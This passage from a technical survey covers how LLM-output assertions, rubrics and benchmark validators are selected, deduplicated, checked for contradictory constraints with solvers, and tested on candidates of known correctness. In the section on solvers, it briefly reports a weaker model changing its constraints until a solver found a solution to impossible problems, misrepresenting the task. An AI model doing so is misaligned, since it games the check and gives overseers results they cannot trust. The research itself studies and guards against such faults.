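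This procedure produces many overlapping assertions. A developer who rewords an instruction several times gets a new set of assertions each time. GPT-4 may also write several functions for a vague criterion such as "concise". One might allow three sentences, another might allow 25 words, and a third might use a language model to judge whether the response is concise. One prompt for summarising lectures had 14 versions, and 10 of the resulting assertions concerned the lecture's central thesis. Shankar and colleagues tested nine prompts, which produced between 15 and 106 candidate assertions each. Keeping all of them was useless because at least one assertion failed every output, good or bad. Some of these assertions crashed, and others required an exact phrase that no output contained.

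To choose among the candidates, SPADE uses a sample of outputs that people have labelled good or bad. An output passes a set of assertions *S* only if it passes every assertion in the set. Shankar and colleagues define two measures:

- Coverage(*S*) is the share of bad outputs that *S* fails.
- FFR(*S*), the false failure rate, is the share of good outputs that *S* fails. It is the rate of false rejections.

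The task is then to minimise the number of assertions in *S*, subject to Coverage(*S*) ≥ α and FFR(*S*) ≤ τ. (AutoPyVerifier, a later method for choosing checks with labelled outputs, puts a penalty on the size of the set.)

A standard solver can handle this once it is written as an integer programme, in which every unknown is 0 or 1. Let x_j be 1 if SPADE keeps assertion j, and let a_ij be 1 if assertion j fails output i. Let u_i be 1 if the programme counts bad output i as caught, and z_i be 1 if it counts good output i as wrongly failed. The programme minimises Σ_j x_j under four conditions:

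- u_i ≤ Σ_j a_ij x_j for every bad output i. A bad output counts as caught only if at least one kept assertion fails it.
- Σ_i u_i ≥ α × (number of bad outputs).
- z_i ≥ a_ij x_j for every good output i and every assertion j. A single kept assertion is enough to lose a good output.
- Σ_i z_i ≤ τ × (number of good outputs).

Problems of this type can be very slow to solve, but the solver took little more than a second with about a hundred assertions and a hundred outputs.

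This version accounts only for faults that appear in the sample. If every labelled output is under 200 words, an assertion that enforces a 200-word limit catches nothing, and the programme drops it. For a prompt that writes emails to new customers, the smallest set was a single assertion, which tested whether the email encouraged the reader to contact the company. It caught all 55 bad emails and failed none of the 43 good ones, because nearly all the bad emails in this sample had the same fault.

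Shankar and colleagues therefore added a second version based on *subsumption*. One assertion subsumes another if every output that passes the first must also pass the second, so that the second can never catch anything new. For example, an assertion that the output is a JSON list with at least two elements subsumes an assertion that the output is a JSON list. The second version minimises

Σ_j x_j + Σ_j s_j,

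where s_j is 1 if SPADE drops assertion j and no kept assertion subsumes it. The limits on coverage and false failures stay as they were. An assertion now adds one to the sum if SPADE keeps it, and also if SPADE drops it with nothing to take its place. The only way to lower the sum is to drop an assertion that a kept one subsumes.

A program can sometimes work out which assertions subsume others if they are ordinary code, but not if they consult a language model. SPADE gives all the assertions to GPT-4 at once and asks for a list of pairs in which one subsumes the other. The labelled outputs then rule out some of these pairs, because an output that passes assertion A and fails assertion B shows that A does not subsume B. Two of the researchers checked the pairs by hand and found 82% of them correct on average, so nearly one pair in five could have led SPADE to drop an assertion that was not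 redundant. GPT-4 also missed some true pairs, though nobody measured how many. For example, SPADE kept two assertions for a code-review prompt that both checked whether the response suggested improvements.

### What SPADE achieved

Shankar and colleagues set α at 60% and τ at 25%, and used about 75 labelled outputs per prompt. They compared both versions with a simple rule that keeps every assertion whose own false failure rate is within the limit. Averaged over the nine prompts, the results were as follows:

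| Selection | Candidates kept | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assertion within the limit by itself | 56% | nearly 100% | 32% |
| Smallest set | 5% | 75% | 12% |
| Smallest set with subsumption | 42% | 93% | 10% |

Shankar and colleagues report that the subsumption version kept 14% fewer assertions and had 21% fewer false failures, but these figures are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, it kept about a quarter fewer assertions and failed about two thirds fewer good outputs.

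The simple rule exceeded the 25% limit on four of the nine prompts. The worst was a prompt for suggesting outfits, where each of the 67 assertions was within the limit, but together they failed 88% of the good outputs. If their errors had been independent, an average false failure rate of about 3% per assertion would have produced this result. A reviewer reading the functions one by one would not have found the problem.

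On that prompt, SPADE cut the assertions from 67 to 40 and false failures to 22%, but the share of bad outputs caught also fell, from 97% to 62%. Subsumption alone therefore does not explain the improvement, because some of the 27 removed assertions caught bad outputs that the other 40 missed. SPADE removed them to meet the limit on false failures or because GPT-4 had wrongly labeled them redundant.

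All these figures come from the same outputs that SPADE used to choose the assertions. They show that the solver stayed within its limits on that sample, but performance on new outputs would probably be somewhat worse. The sample is also partly artificial, because Shankar and colleagues generated the inputs for six of the nine prompts with ChatGPT. GPT-4 is a much weaker programmer than the models of late 2026, so the share of useless candidates is out of date. False failures would still accumulate in any large set of imperfect checks, since each added check can wrongly fail more outputs.

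### Overlap in written rubrics

Much of the 2026 research on redundancy concerns rubrics, which are lists of criteria written in ordinary language rather than executable code. A language model writes the criteria, and a language model decides whether a response meets each one. Scoring also differs from that of code checks, since rubrics usually add up or average the criteria, and duplicates matter most when scores are combined this way.

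In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) have a model propose criteria after reading eight sample responses. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, it is too broad to separate them, and the model breaks it into narrower ones. Splitting criteria easily creates overlap, so a model then discards any new criterion that largely repeats an existing one. Another filter discards criteria that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The process stops after the filters reject 15 proposals. On average, it starts with 7.4 criteria and ends with about 20.

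Their analysis shows why overlap limits the value of a longer list. Suppose a rubric with *m* equally weighted criteria has to pick the better of two responses. Each criterion leans towards the right answer by an amount μ and has random error with variance σ², and the errors of any two criteria have correlation ρ. Then

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp( −(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ).

The last fraction can be read as an effective number of criteria. With no correlation it equals *m*, so each new criterion raises it by one. With a correlation of 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones and twenty are equivalent to 3.0, and the limit is 3.3 however many are added.

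Some correlation survives the filter, so Shen and colleagues also reduce the weight of criteria that tend to agree. They set the weights in proportion to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the criteria's scores and **1** is a column of ones. They can estimate Σ from unlabelled responses. For criteria of equal variance, one that is unrelated to the rest gets a weight of 1, and two that have a correlation of 0.8 only with each other get 0.75 each. Two almost identical criteria would get 0.71 each, or 1.41 together. The method therefore reduces double counting but does not eliminate it. (Statistical models of correlated checks address the same problem for validators.)

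On JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one response is right and the other wrong, this weighting raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 70.0% to 73.3%, a difference of only about 12 pairs. When the process ran longer, until 20 rejections, accuracy fell to 66.3% with equal weights but held at 73.1% with the adjusted weights, as one would expect if the extra criteria mostly repeated earlier ones. On a much larger set of 10,200 human preferences, the gain was 2.5 points, which is too large to be sampling error. The main experiments do not test the overlap filter separately, so its contribution is unknown.

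Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, tried to measure redundancy by removing criteria. They took training data in which most examples had at least seven model-written criteria, masked one to three at random, and retrained a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer. Its accuracy was 95.65% with all the criteria, and 95.70%, 95.23% and 95.37% in the three masked versions. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant.

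The experiment shows that the model could do without any few of the criteria, but not that those criteria are redundant. A good response is often better than a bad one in several ways, so criteria about different qualities can all point to the same winner. The model also sees the responses and may rely on them more than on the criteria. A similar test on a validator could mislead in the same way. If few candidates break a constraint, deleting its check changes few verdicts, even if no other check enforces that constraint.

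### The case for keeping near-duplicates

*Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps all paraphrased criteria, and removes a criterion before scoring only if its text exactly matches an earlier one. One model writes the criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, it usually writes three to seven criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. The final score is a weighted average.

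A model that merges similar criteria has to judge which ones are similar, and may introduce its own bias. Merging also removes repetition, which may be a sign that a criterion is important if several roles asked for it independently.

GPT-4's results in SPADE support the first reason, since almost a fifth of the overlaps it reported were not real. The second reason is less convincing because all five roles are the same model with different instructions, so their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies as much as the importance of the criterion. The rule also treats agreement inconsistently. It removes one copy when two roles write the same sentence but keeps both when they express the same idea in different words, so the idea counts twice.

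One of their experiments bears on this indirectly. With a small model on JudgeBench, criteria from a single generic evaluator gave an accuracy of 40.9%. Pooling the criteria from five runs of that evaluator gave 45.1%, and using the five roles, which have different points of view, gave 55.1%. This comparison does not show whether Fu and colleagues would have done better or worse by merging the paraphrases.

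Removing exact copies may remove very little. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write criteria for each step a question-answering agent takes and to score the step on each criterion. The average score is the reward. When they varied the number of criteria from one to nine, nine criteria covered only about three distinct themes. Nearly all the repetition was paraphrase rather than identical wording.

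Tian and colleagues, much like Fu and colleagues, interpret the paraphrases as a way for the model to give important themes more weight. Their own results give this little support, since the extra emphasis brought no visible benefit. The agent answered the most questions correctly, 42.8%, when the model wrote three criteria per step. It did worse with five or seven and only partly recovered with nine. The exact peak is uncertain because the test had 500 questions.

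Which position is right depends mainly on the aggregation rule. When scores are averaged, repeating a criterion gives it more weight, which can be useful if the repeats come from independent sources, such as different people. Even then, keeping one criterion with a weight of two would be clearer, because a developer can see and change that number. Repetition by a single model is poor evidence that a criterion is important. In SPADE, for example, the number of assertions on a topic depended partly on how often the developer had reworded the instruction.

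In a validator whose checks must all pass, a second copy of a check cannot add emphasis, because each check can already fail a candidate on its own. Adding a similar check can only reject more candidates, which helps if those candidates are wrong and does harm if they are correct. The choice between two similar checks therefore depends on the candidates on which they disagree. A developer can find these easily by running both checks on the same candidates and reading only the cases with different verdicts. For example, if two word counters differ only in how they count hyphenated words, every such case will contain a hyphen. The developer then has to decide how words should be counted for the task and delete the counter that does it differently.

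Two checks can agree on every input in a sample and still test different conditions. For example, a check for a 200-word limit and a check for a banned word give identical verdicts if every text is within the limit and none contains the word. Before deleting one of two checks that always agree, a developer needs inputs that violate the condition each one is supposed to test.

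## Contradictory constraints and how they are detected

Near-duplicate checks can contradict each other, but contradictions also arise without duplication. Two constraints or two checks may be impossible to satisfy together, a constraint may rule out something the task needs, or a check may contradict the instruction it is supposed to enforce. The repair depends on which of these conflicts is present.

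### Four kinds of contradiction

One CCTU task asked which two countries had agreed in March 2023 to trade in their own currencies. Qwen3-32B wrote the constraints, which required the answer to be a valid JSON object with one field for the countries and one for the date, to contain 15 to 20 words, and to end with a full stop.

A response can't both be a JSON object and end with a full stop, because a JSON object ends with a closing brace. If a full stop is added after the brace, the response as a whole is no longer a JSON object.

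The students who reviewed the benchmark changed the wording so that the answer must include a JSON object instead of being one. A response can now add a full stop after the object. The change also makes the length requirement easier to meet, because a model can write a sentence around the object. Under the old wording, it had to pad the object with extra fields to reach 15 words, since the two fields and their values come to six words when the country names are one word each.

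Another task asked for the total wattage of two kitchen appliances. The agent had to call a look-up tool once for each appliance, but a constraint allowed only one tool call in total, so the constraint conflicted with the task itself. The students raised the limit to two, which makes the task possible but leaves no room for a failed call.

A milder case involved a question about who won Egypt's presidential election in December 2023. Answering it takes one look-up, but the constraint required at least three rounds of interaction because Qwen3-32B had based it on a reference solution that included false starts. The students turned the minimum into a maximum. Ye and colleagues describe the original as a mismatch between the constraint and the structure of the question, but an agent could still have satisfied it by making an unnecessary call before answering. The validator would have passed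 that agent and failed one that found the answer straight away.

The over-strict Markdown check in CCTU contradicted its instruction. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, uses "instruction–verification mismatch" for tests that reject behaviour the task allows or enforce a requirement the task never states. Some candidates may still satisfy both the instruction and the check, but none can if the instruction requires lower case throughout and the check looks for a capitalised word. BenchGuard, the tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), looks for these mismatches by reading a task's instruction, reference solution and evaluation script together.

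Finally, two checks can be impossible to pass together even if the constraints behind them are compatible. The currency task would have this fault if the students had repaired only its wording. A JSON function that Ye and colleagues print for a different task rejects any response that doesn't begin with an opening brace and end with a closing one. If a function like that were kept alongside a check for a final full stop, every response would fail, even though the repaired instruction was sound. Anyone who repairs a constraint therefore has to check the code too.

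### Impossible or merely hard

A very demanding task can look contradictory. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *SEIF*, needed a rule for telling the two apart because their training method rewards difficulty. One language model adds constraints to simple instructions, and a second model tries to follow them. The first model earns more when the second fails more of the constraints, so it could do very well by writing impossible instructions. (The list of constraint types it can draw on even includes "contradictory constraints", with a five-character quotation of 1,000 words as the example.) A filter, also a language model, gives contradictory instructions no reward. Another model judges the responses, so this method doesn't depend on validation code, but the filter's criteria apply equally well to code:

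| Conflict | Example |
|---|---|
| One property must have two values | All in lower case, with one word in upper case |
| Incompatible structures | One sentence and three paragraphs |
| Incompatible languages | Entirely in Chinese and in lower-case English |
| A fixed phrase breaks a general rule | A paragraph must begin with "Agreement" in a text without capitals |
| The source lacks the required items | The text to draw on doesn't contain them, and the response may not add new ones |

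The filter may report a conflict only if it can identify the constraints that exclude each other. A tight word limit is not enough. One of its worked examples is an instruction to write a book review of at most 100 words that covers three plot points and their effects, traces the development of two characters, and begins and ends with set phrases. The filter should accept this instruction because a concise enough review could meet all of these requirements.

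The criteria have a gap, because the filter looks for a *pair* of constraints that exclude each other, and some conflicts need three. Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, give an example about email addresses. Suppose a string must contain exactly one @ sign, must end with a full stop, and must have no full stop after an @ sign. Any two of these are compatible:

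- "ab@cd." has one @ sign and ends with a full stop.
- "ab@cdcom" has one @ sign and no full stop after it.
- "abc." ends with a full stop and has no @ sign for it to follow.

The three constraints cannot all be met, because a full stop at the end must come after the @ sign. A filter that compares constraints only two at a time would accept this set.

Ren and colleagues compared their filter with human judgements on 400 examples and found it was about 80% accurate. The filter still seems to have helped, because a model they trained without it scored 3 to 6 points lower on three benchmarks.

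*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a looser filter, which also rejects a constraint if it makes the whole set "nearly impossible to follow". That is reasonable in a benchmark that tests which of several conflicting instructions a model obeys, where general difficulty is a distraction. It would be a poor rule for CCTU, because nearly impossible tasks separate the best models.

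### Asking a model to find conflicts

There are three main ways to look for a contradiction, and they differ in what they can prove.

| Method | Evidence of a conflict | Evidence that there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model | The model's opinion | The model's opinion |
| Search for an output that passes every check | None, since a failed search proves nothing | The output itself |
| Translate the constraints for a solver | A proof about the constraints as translated | A solution to the constraints as translated |

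CCTU first used a model, Qwen3-32B, to check for conflicting constraints, with mixed results. The filter's prompt described all three of the conflicts above, yet the students still had to revise 44 of the 200 tasks. Unless Ye and colleagues added those examples later, the model missed conflicts that its prompt described. The order of the steps may have contributed. The model merged the constraints into the task's background description after the filter had run, so the filter could not catch conflicts introduced by the merging. The filter also ran repeatedly until it found no conflict, so it had several chances to miss the same one.

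He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, measured how well models detect conflicts. They wrote 100 simple instructions and had GPT-4o add constraints of six types, such as length, format and style. GPT-4o then wrote further constraints that conflicted with the first ones, and people corrected the results. This produced 864 instructions with one conflict each. In every test, a model read the 100 instructions without a conflict and up to 100 with one type of conflict, and said whether each contained a conflict. The score was

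F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of conflicts found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of conflicts missed. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, 91.5%, and Claude-4.5-Sonnet came second with 87.3%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always reports a conflict gets 67% when half the instructions contain one.

The scores also indicate what kinds of errors the models made. Claude-4.5-Sonnet scored exactly 88.5% on five of the nine types of conflict. A model gets this score if it finds all 100 conflicts and raises 26 false alarms (200/226). Its other four scores are consistent with the same 26 false alarms and a few missed conflicts. DeepSeek-R1's scores are consistent with only 8 false alarms but more missed conflicts. Some of the false alarms may have been real conflicts that the annotators overlooked.

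False alarms are a serious problem if contradictions are rare. Suppose 50 tasks in 1,000 are contradictory, and a model finds all of them but also flags 26% of the rest. It flags 297 tasks, and 247 of those are sound. A reviewer would still have fewer tasks to read, but a developer who deleted every flagged task would lose about a quarter of the sound ones.

Older models had particular trouble with conflicts between different types of constraint, such as when a required phrase rules out a required keyword. Claude-3.5-Sonnet averaged 92.7% on conflicts within one type and 74.6% on conflicts between types. The difference was only 1.4 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet.

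Models usually don't mention a conflict unless someone asks. When He and colleagues simply gave models instructions with one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without comment 97.5% of the time, and even Claude-4.5-Sonnet pointed out the conflict only 45% of the time. In the more recent *VCIFBench* (2026), a benchmark of instructions about videos, the model attempted the task without recognising the conflict in 94.1% of 152 responses to contradictory instructions, usually by satisfying some constraints and ignoring others. Benchmark developers therefore can't count on the models they test to report bad tasks.

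Telling a model to look for conflicts before it answers changes its behaviour, but also leads it to question consistent instructions. With such a prompt, GPT-4o asked for clarification on 96 of 100 contradictory instructions and on 40 of 100 that had no conflict.

### Searching for an output that passes

An output that satisfies every constraint, which logicians call a *witness*, proves that the constraints are compatible. CCTU's reference solutions should have been witnesses, because Qwen3-32B was required to write constraints that they satisfied. It failed to do so in the wattage task, where any correct solution makes two calls but the limit was one. A program could have detected this without a language model by counting the calls in the reference solution. Running the whole validator on that solution is a more general version of this test.

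Chen and colleagues asked models to find the witness themselves. They wrote requirements for twelve kinds of string, including email addresses, passwords and ISBNs, and combined them with their negations into 340 sets. Of these, 283 could be satisfied and 57 could not. For each set, a model either produced a string or answered that none existed. A checker then tested the answer, and if it was wrong, the model could try again, up to a limit of five calls.

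The study used two types of checker. One is a Python function that takes a string and returns whether it meets a requirement, much like the checks in a validator. The other is a formula for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical formulas true and can sometimes prove that none exist. If a model answers that no string meets all the requirements, a Python function has no string to check, but a solver can test the claim.

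The difference was large when Chen and colleagues wrote the checkers by hand. GPT-4o by itself identified the contradictory sets with an F1 of 64%. With only Python functions as checkers, its F1 was 63% to 68%, depending on the feedback it received. F1 rose to 95% when Python functions tested the strings, a solver tested the claims that no string existed, and the model received an explanation of each error.

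Models wrote the Python functions much more reliably than the formulas. Three of the four models wrote functions that gave the right verdict on all ten test strings for every requirement, and the smallest, Llama-3.1-8b, did so for at least 98% of its functions. Somewhat more than 75% of the formulas from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 passed the same test, compared with fewer than 20% of those from Llama-3.1-8b. With model-written checkers, the best F1 for contradictory sets was about 88% of the F1 with handwritten checkers. These are 2024 models, so current ones probably write better formulas.

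Chen and colleagues also warn that a model's answer and its checker can share an error. When they do, a passing string shows only that the functions are compatible, and the requirements may still contradict each other.

### Solvers and minimal conflicting subsets

A solver can also help identify which constraints conflict. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had language models translate scheduling, seating and similar problems into a formal language, then used a solver to look for solutions. If none existed, the program searched for a minimal conflicting subset of the constraints (a minimal unsatisfiable core).

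Let *B* be the fixed facts of the problem and *C* the set of constraints, and suppose that *B* ∪ *C* has no solution. A subset *C\** of *C* is a minimal conflicting subset if

- *B* ∪ *C\** has no solution, and
- *B* ∪ (*C\** \ {*c*}) has a solution for every constraint *c* in *C\**.

The program finds a conflicting subset of the constraints in which every member is necessary for the conflict. It removes each constraint in turn, uses the solver to check whether the remaining constraints have a solution, and restores the removed constraint only if they do.

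Take the three requirements for the email address and add a fourth, that the string has at most 40 characters:

1. Remove the length limit. The other three still have no solution, so the limit stays out.
2. Remove "exactly one @ sign". Now "abc." is a solution, so the requirement goes back.
3. Remove "ends with a full stop". Now "ab@cdcom" is a solution, so it goes back.
4. Remove "no full stop after an @ sign". Now "ab@cd." is a solution, so it goes back.

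The result is the original three requirements. This takes one call to the solver per constraint, and it finds conflicts of any size. (A task with several separate conflicts needs another round after each repair.)

In one of Sarkar's examples, a model had to draw up a five-day roster for six workers. The minimal conflicting subset contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and a limit on each of the six workers. Comparing constraints in pairs would therefore not have revealed the conflict. When given all seven together, the model identified that its staffing requirement was stricter than the one in the text, and relaxed it.

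### Where the solver route breaks

The roster problem had a solution, but its translation was contradictory. When a solver proves that there is no solution, either the task is impossible or the translation is wrong, and the proof doesn't show which. The minimal conflicting subset of constraints narrows the search, but someone still has to compare those constraints with the original text.

Translation was the weak point in Sarkar's experiments. On 77 problems of seven kinds, his main model translated six kinds without error. The seventh kind, scheduling problems, requires counting across workers and days, and the model got none of these right at first and only a third after repair. Using the solver with repair gave the right result on 89.6% of all 77 problems, whereas the same model reasoning in ordinary language reached 98.7% and recognised all 14 impossible problems. For small problems,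 asking a good model to reason may therefore work better than using a solver, although it provides no proof.

The minimal conflicting subset was more useful to a weaker model. When that model was told only that the solver had found no solution, it often kept changing its constraints until the solver returned one. It produced solutions to 79% of the impossible problems this way. With the subset, the figure fell to 7%. Letting a model automatically repair contradictory tasks carries the same risk, because the model can remove a conflict by misrepresenting the task.

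One way to find translation errors is to translate the same sentence several times and compare the results. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. A solver then compared the translations in both directions and, for 12 of the requirements, found a situation that one translation allowed and another ruled out. In their example, a requirement gives a temperature range of 33 to 40°C, and the translations differ on whether exactly 33 or exactly 40 is acceptable.

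This comparison would also distinguish "under twenty words" from "at most twenty words", which the back-translation filter in AutoIF could not do. The comparison would miss a misreading shared by all five translations.

Solvers also sometimes fail to determine whether constraints can be satisfied. Chen and colleagues translated their 340 sets by hand and gave a solver five seconds for each. It returned no answer for 56, and on inspection they found that 53 of these could be satisfied and 3 could not. Conditions such as "reads the same backwards" are easy to test in Python but hard for a solver.

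Many constraints don't translate into logic. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides constraints into logical ones, for which a model writes Python code, and semantic ones, such as a positive tone, which a model judges directly. It uses a solver only to combine the verdicts on one finished response, so the solver can't show whether another response would satisfy every constraint.

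In an example from He and colleagues, an email must begin with "I hope this message finds you well" and must also begin with an apology. Because "apology" has no formal definition, a solver that handles only the phrase will find no conflict. Satisfying some of the constraints is therefore little evidence that the rest can be satisfied too, but a contradiction among some of them makes the whole task impossible, provided they were translated correctly.

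### The effect on a benchmark score

If every check must pass, every model fails a contradictory task, so the task looks very hard in the results. Suppose 10 of CCTU's 200 tasks were still contradictory after the students' review. The highest possible score would be 95%, but readers would see no sign of a problem in the scores, because removing those tasks would raise the best model's perfect solve rate only from 18.17% to 19.1% and leave the ranking unchanged.

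As a model improves, impossible tasks make up a larger share of its failures. If a model solves 36 of the 200 tasks, only 6% of its 164 failures are on impossible tasks. If it solves 180, half of its 20 failures are. Its developers could then easily spend months trying to fix a weakness it doesn't have. Selecting tasks for their difficulty also raises the share that are impossible. If there are 40 tasks that no model solves, and a developer turns them into a harder benchmark, a quarter of the new benchmark is impossible.

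Averaging the checks reduces a contradiction's effect on the score but makes the contradiction harder to detect. If two of a task's seven checks contradict each other, a response can still pass six. Every model therefore loses at least a seventh of the score, but no task has a pass rate of zero to reveal the problem.

A check that contradicts the task's instruction can affect models unequally. If the instruction asks for plain text but the check requires Markdown, a model that follows the instruction fails, while one that uses Markdown by default passes. The task's pass rate then looks normal, and the benchmark gives a higher rank to the model that didn't follow the instruction.

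## Testing a validator on work of known correctness

A benchmark's scores don't show whether its validators work. A low pass rate can mean that the task is hard, that it is contradictory, or that the check is too strict, and errors that cancel out can produce a plausible pass rate. Reading the code helps, but two consecutive readers in CCTU approved a Markdown check that didn't match its constraint.

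Some faults also lie in code that a reviewer may never open. While building VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues examined 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench. On 35 of them, the program that summarised the test results counted skipped tests as passed, so a candidate could pass even if correct tests were never run on it. In all, they dropped 45 of the 267 tasks they had collected because of confirmed defects in the official validators or answer keys.

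A more direct method is to run the validator on candidates whose correctness is already known, so that every wrong verdict can be identified. The candidates have to include both correct and wrong work, because otherwise a validator that accepts everything or rejects everything could make no errors.

### Building the candidates

Zhang and colleagues took their labels from official validators, so they had to test those validators first.

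In τ²-bench, the reference solution is a list of actions, and a program can derive the other candidates from it:

| Candidate | How it differs from the reference solution | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | No difference | Pass |
| Empty attempt | The agent does nothing | Fail |
| Near-miss | One step is missing, or one value is slightly off | Fail |
| Harmless variant | It has an extra step that changes nothing, such as a second look-up | Pass |

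Suppose the task is to refund the second ticket in a booking. One near-miss skips the refund, and another refunds the third ticket. A validator that only checks whether the agent refunded something would reject the near-miss with no refund but accept the one that refunded the wrong ticket.

In Terminal-Bench and TB-Science, the reference solution is a script, and a candidate is the state of the machine after the script runs. Zhang and colleagues cut the script short or removed its last working line. They also damaged single output files, for example by multiplying a number by 1.1, deleting a record or emptying the file.

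Damage of this kind may be harmless, because a deleted line may only have printed a message. The official Terminal-Bench tests accepted 44 of 133 altered candidates. Zhang and colleagues examined the 44 and found that 34 met every requirement of the task and only 10 revealed a gap in the tests, so treating all 44 as mistakes by the tests would have overstated their errors more than fourfold.

### Five gates

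Zhang and colleagues trusted an official validator's verdicts on a task only if the validator and the candidates passed a series of tests, which they call gates:

1. The validator accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others, so it cannot be returning the same verdict every time.
3. If one check is deleted, the verdict on at least one candidate changes.
4. Someone examines every unexpected verdict by hand and decides whether the candidate or the validator is at fault.
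5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

The fifth gate can matter even for ordinary code. Yin and colleagues found a Terminal-Bench task on which the same candidate passed the official tests on some runs and failed them on others.

Zhang and colleagues applied all five gates to τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only the first, second and fourth to Terminal-Bench and TB-Science. The first gate removed 33 of the 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. The reference solution failed the task's own tests on 22 and got no verdict on 10, and one environment could not be built. Zhang and colleagues attributed these failures to their own set-up. Excluding the tasks was reasonable, but any official validator that wrongly rejected its own reference solution would also have been excluded instead of being counted as defective.

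The gates would also fail to catch a validator that accepts only the reference solution when that solution is the only correct candidate, as on SWE-bench Verified. Yin and colleagues guard against this in their own audit by requiring at least one correct candidate that such a validator would reject.

### Deleting a check to see what changes

The third gate also helps find redundant checks. If a candidate fails with a check in place and passes without it, no other check covers the same fault. If removing the check changes no verdicts, either another check covers the condition or no candidate in the set violates it.

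Yin and colleagues tell these apart by deleting a second check as well. Suppose a validator has two functions that enforce a 100-word limit, and one candidate has 130 words but is otherwise correct.

| Version of the validator | Verdict on the 130-word text |
|---|---|
| Both word counters | Fail |
| Without the first | Fail |
| Without the second | Fail |
| Without either | Pass |

Deleting either word counter alone doesn't change the result, because the other still rejects the text. Deleting both lets the text through, which shows that it violates the limit and that the two checks overlap. If every candidate were under 100 words, all four versions of the validator would return a pass, and the set would need a longer text to test the counters. The overlap has been shown only for the candidates tested.

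Yin and colleagues used paired deletions to show that their candidates could test a check that another check was hiding, and they documented 87 such cases. A developer could use the same comparison to remove redundant code, though that was not their aim.

Adding checks one at a time gives similar information. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote a deliberately faulty validator for mathematical answers and repaired it in steps. The first version accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it looked for the right number anywhere in the response. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28. Adding a check for contradictory final answers left the count at 28, probably because the marker requirement had already rejected the contradictory answers in the set. A stricter numerical comparison reduced it to zero.

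### How model-written validators err

Zhang and colleagues had GLM-5.2 write validators for the 33 remaining Terminal-Bench tasks. The table counts a missing verdict as an error.

| Harness | Reference solutions accepted | Empty attempts rejected | Cut or corrupted work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ordinary harnesses | 30–42% | 64–94% | 63–91% |
| Veritas | 45% | 97% | 89% |
| Claude Code with Veritas's three parts | 52% | 100% | 94% |

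The validators from Veritas rejected nearly all the wrong work but accepted only 15 of the 33 reference solutions. With so few tasks, the true acceptance rate could be from about 30% to 62%, but even at 62% the validators would reject more than a third of the reference solutions. The high rejection rates alone don't show that the validators are reliable, since a validator that rejected everything would also reject all the wrong work.

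For VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues had 19 models write validators for 222 tasks and ran the validators on 4,993 candidates. Every model's validators judged wrong work more accurately than correct work. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21% and 70% of the correct work and rejected between 79% and 96% of the wrong work. GPT-6-astra had the best overall score; its validators accepted 67% of the correct work and rejected 95% of the wrong work.

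Validators rejected correct work most often when they had to judge the state that an agent left behind. Averaged over the models, they accepted 28% of correct work on those tasks, compared with 40% on software fixes and 79% on tasks that only required the right function calls. On the function-call tasks, eight of the 19 models were better at accepting correct work than at rejecting wrong work, so model-written validators are not always too strict.

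Few individual validators perform near these averages. In a separate run with GPT-6-astra, 123 of the 222 validators accepted every correct candidate, 76 accepted none of them, and 23 accepted some. Across nine models, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from validators that rejected every candidate for their task, right or wrong.

A validator that rejects everything also rejects the reference solution, so testing validators on that one solution would expose those behind about nine in ten false rejections. But many tasks have no reference solution, and Zhang and colleagues designed Veritas for those tasks.

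Unusual approaches explain only a small part of why validators reject correct solutions. GPT-6-astra's validators accepted 57% of solutions that met the requirements in a different way, but they accepted only 69% of the reference solutions and 68% of copies of them with cosmetic changes.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a study of how to check agent-built software, found that only 0.7% to 2.3% of model-written tests were themselves wrong. Most of the wrong ones required behaviour that the specification left open. This low rate may be compatible with the findings above, despite the apparent contradiction, because it is per test and a correct program has to pass every test. A validator with 30 tests, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, would have a 45% chance of containing at least one bad test (1 − 0.98³⁰).

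### Wrong verdicts and missing ones

Validators also fail by returning no verdict, because the model never delivered a file or because the code crashed or ran out of time. The pi harness's validators had a kappa of 0.67 on the Terminal-Bench candidates they judged, the best of any harness. But 67 of the 189 candidates received no verdict, and counting those as errors lowered kappa to 0.05.

Veritas's validators left only 7 candidates unjudged, so missing verdicts cannot explain their strictness. Even if all 7 were among the 33 reference solutions, the validators explicitly rejected at least 11 others.

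Counting wrong rejections separately from missing verdicts is useful because they need different fixes. Of the 1,566 correct candidates in VerifierBench, GPT-6-astra's validators rejected 545 and gave no verdict on 9, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rejected 325 and gave no verdict on 244. More reliable execution could help DeepSeek V4 Pro's validators a good deal but would do almost nothing for GPT-6-astra's.

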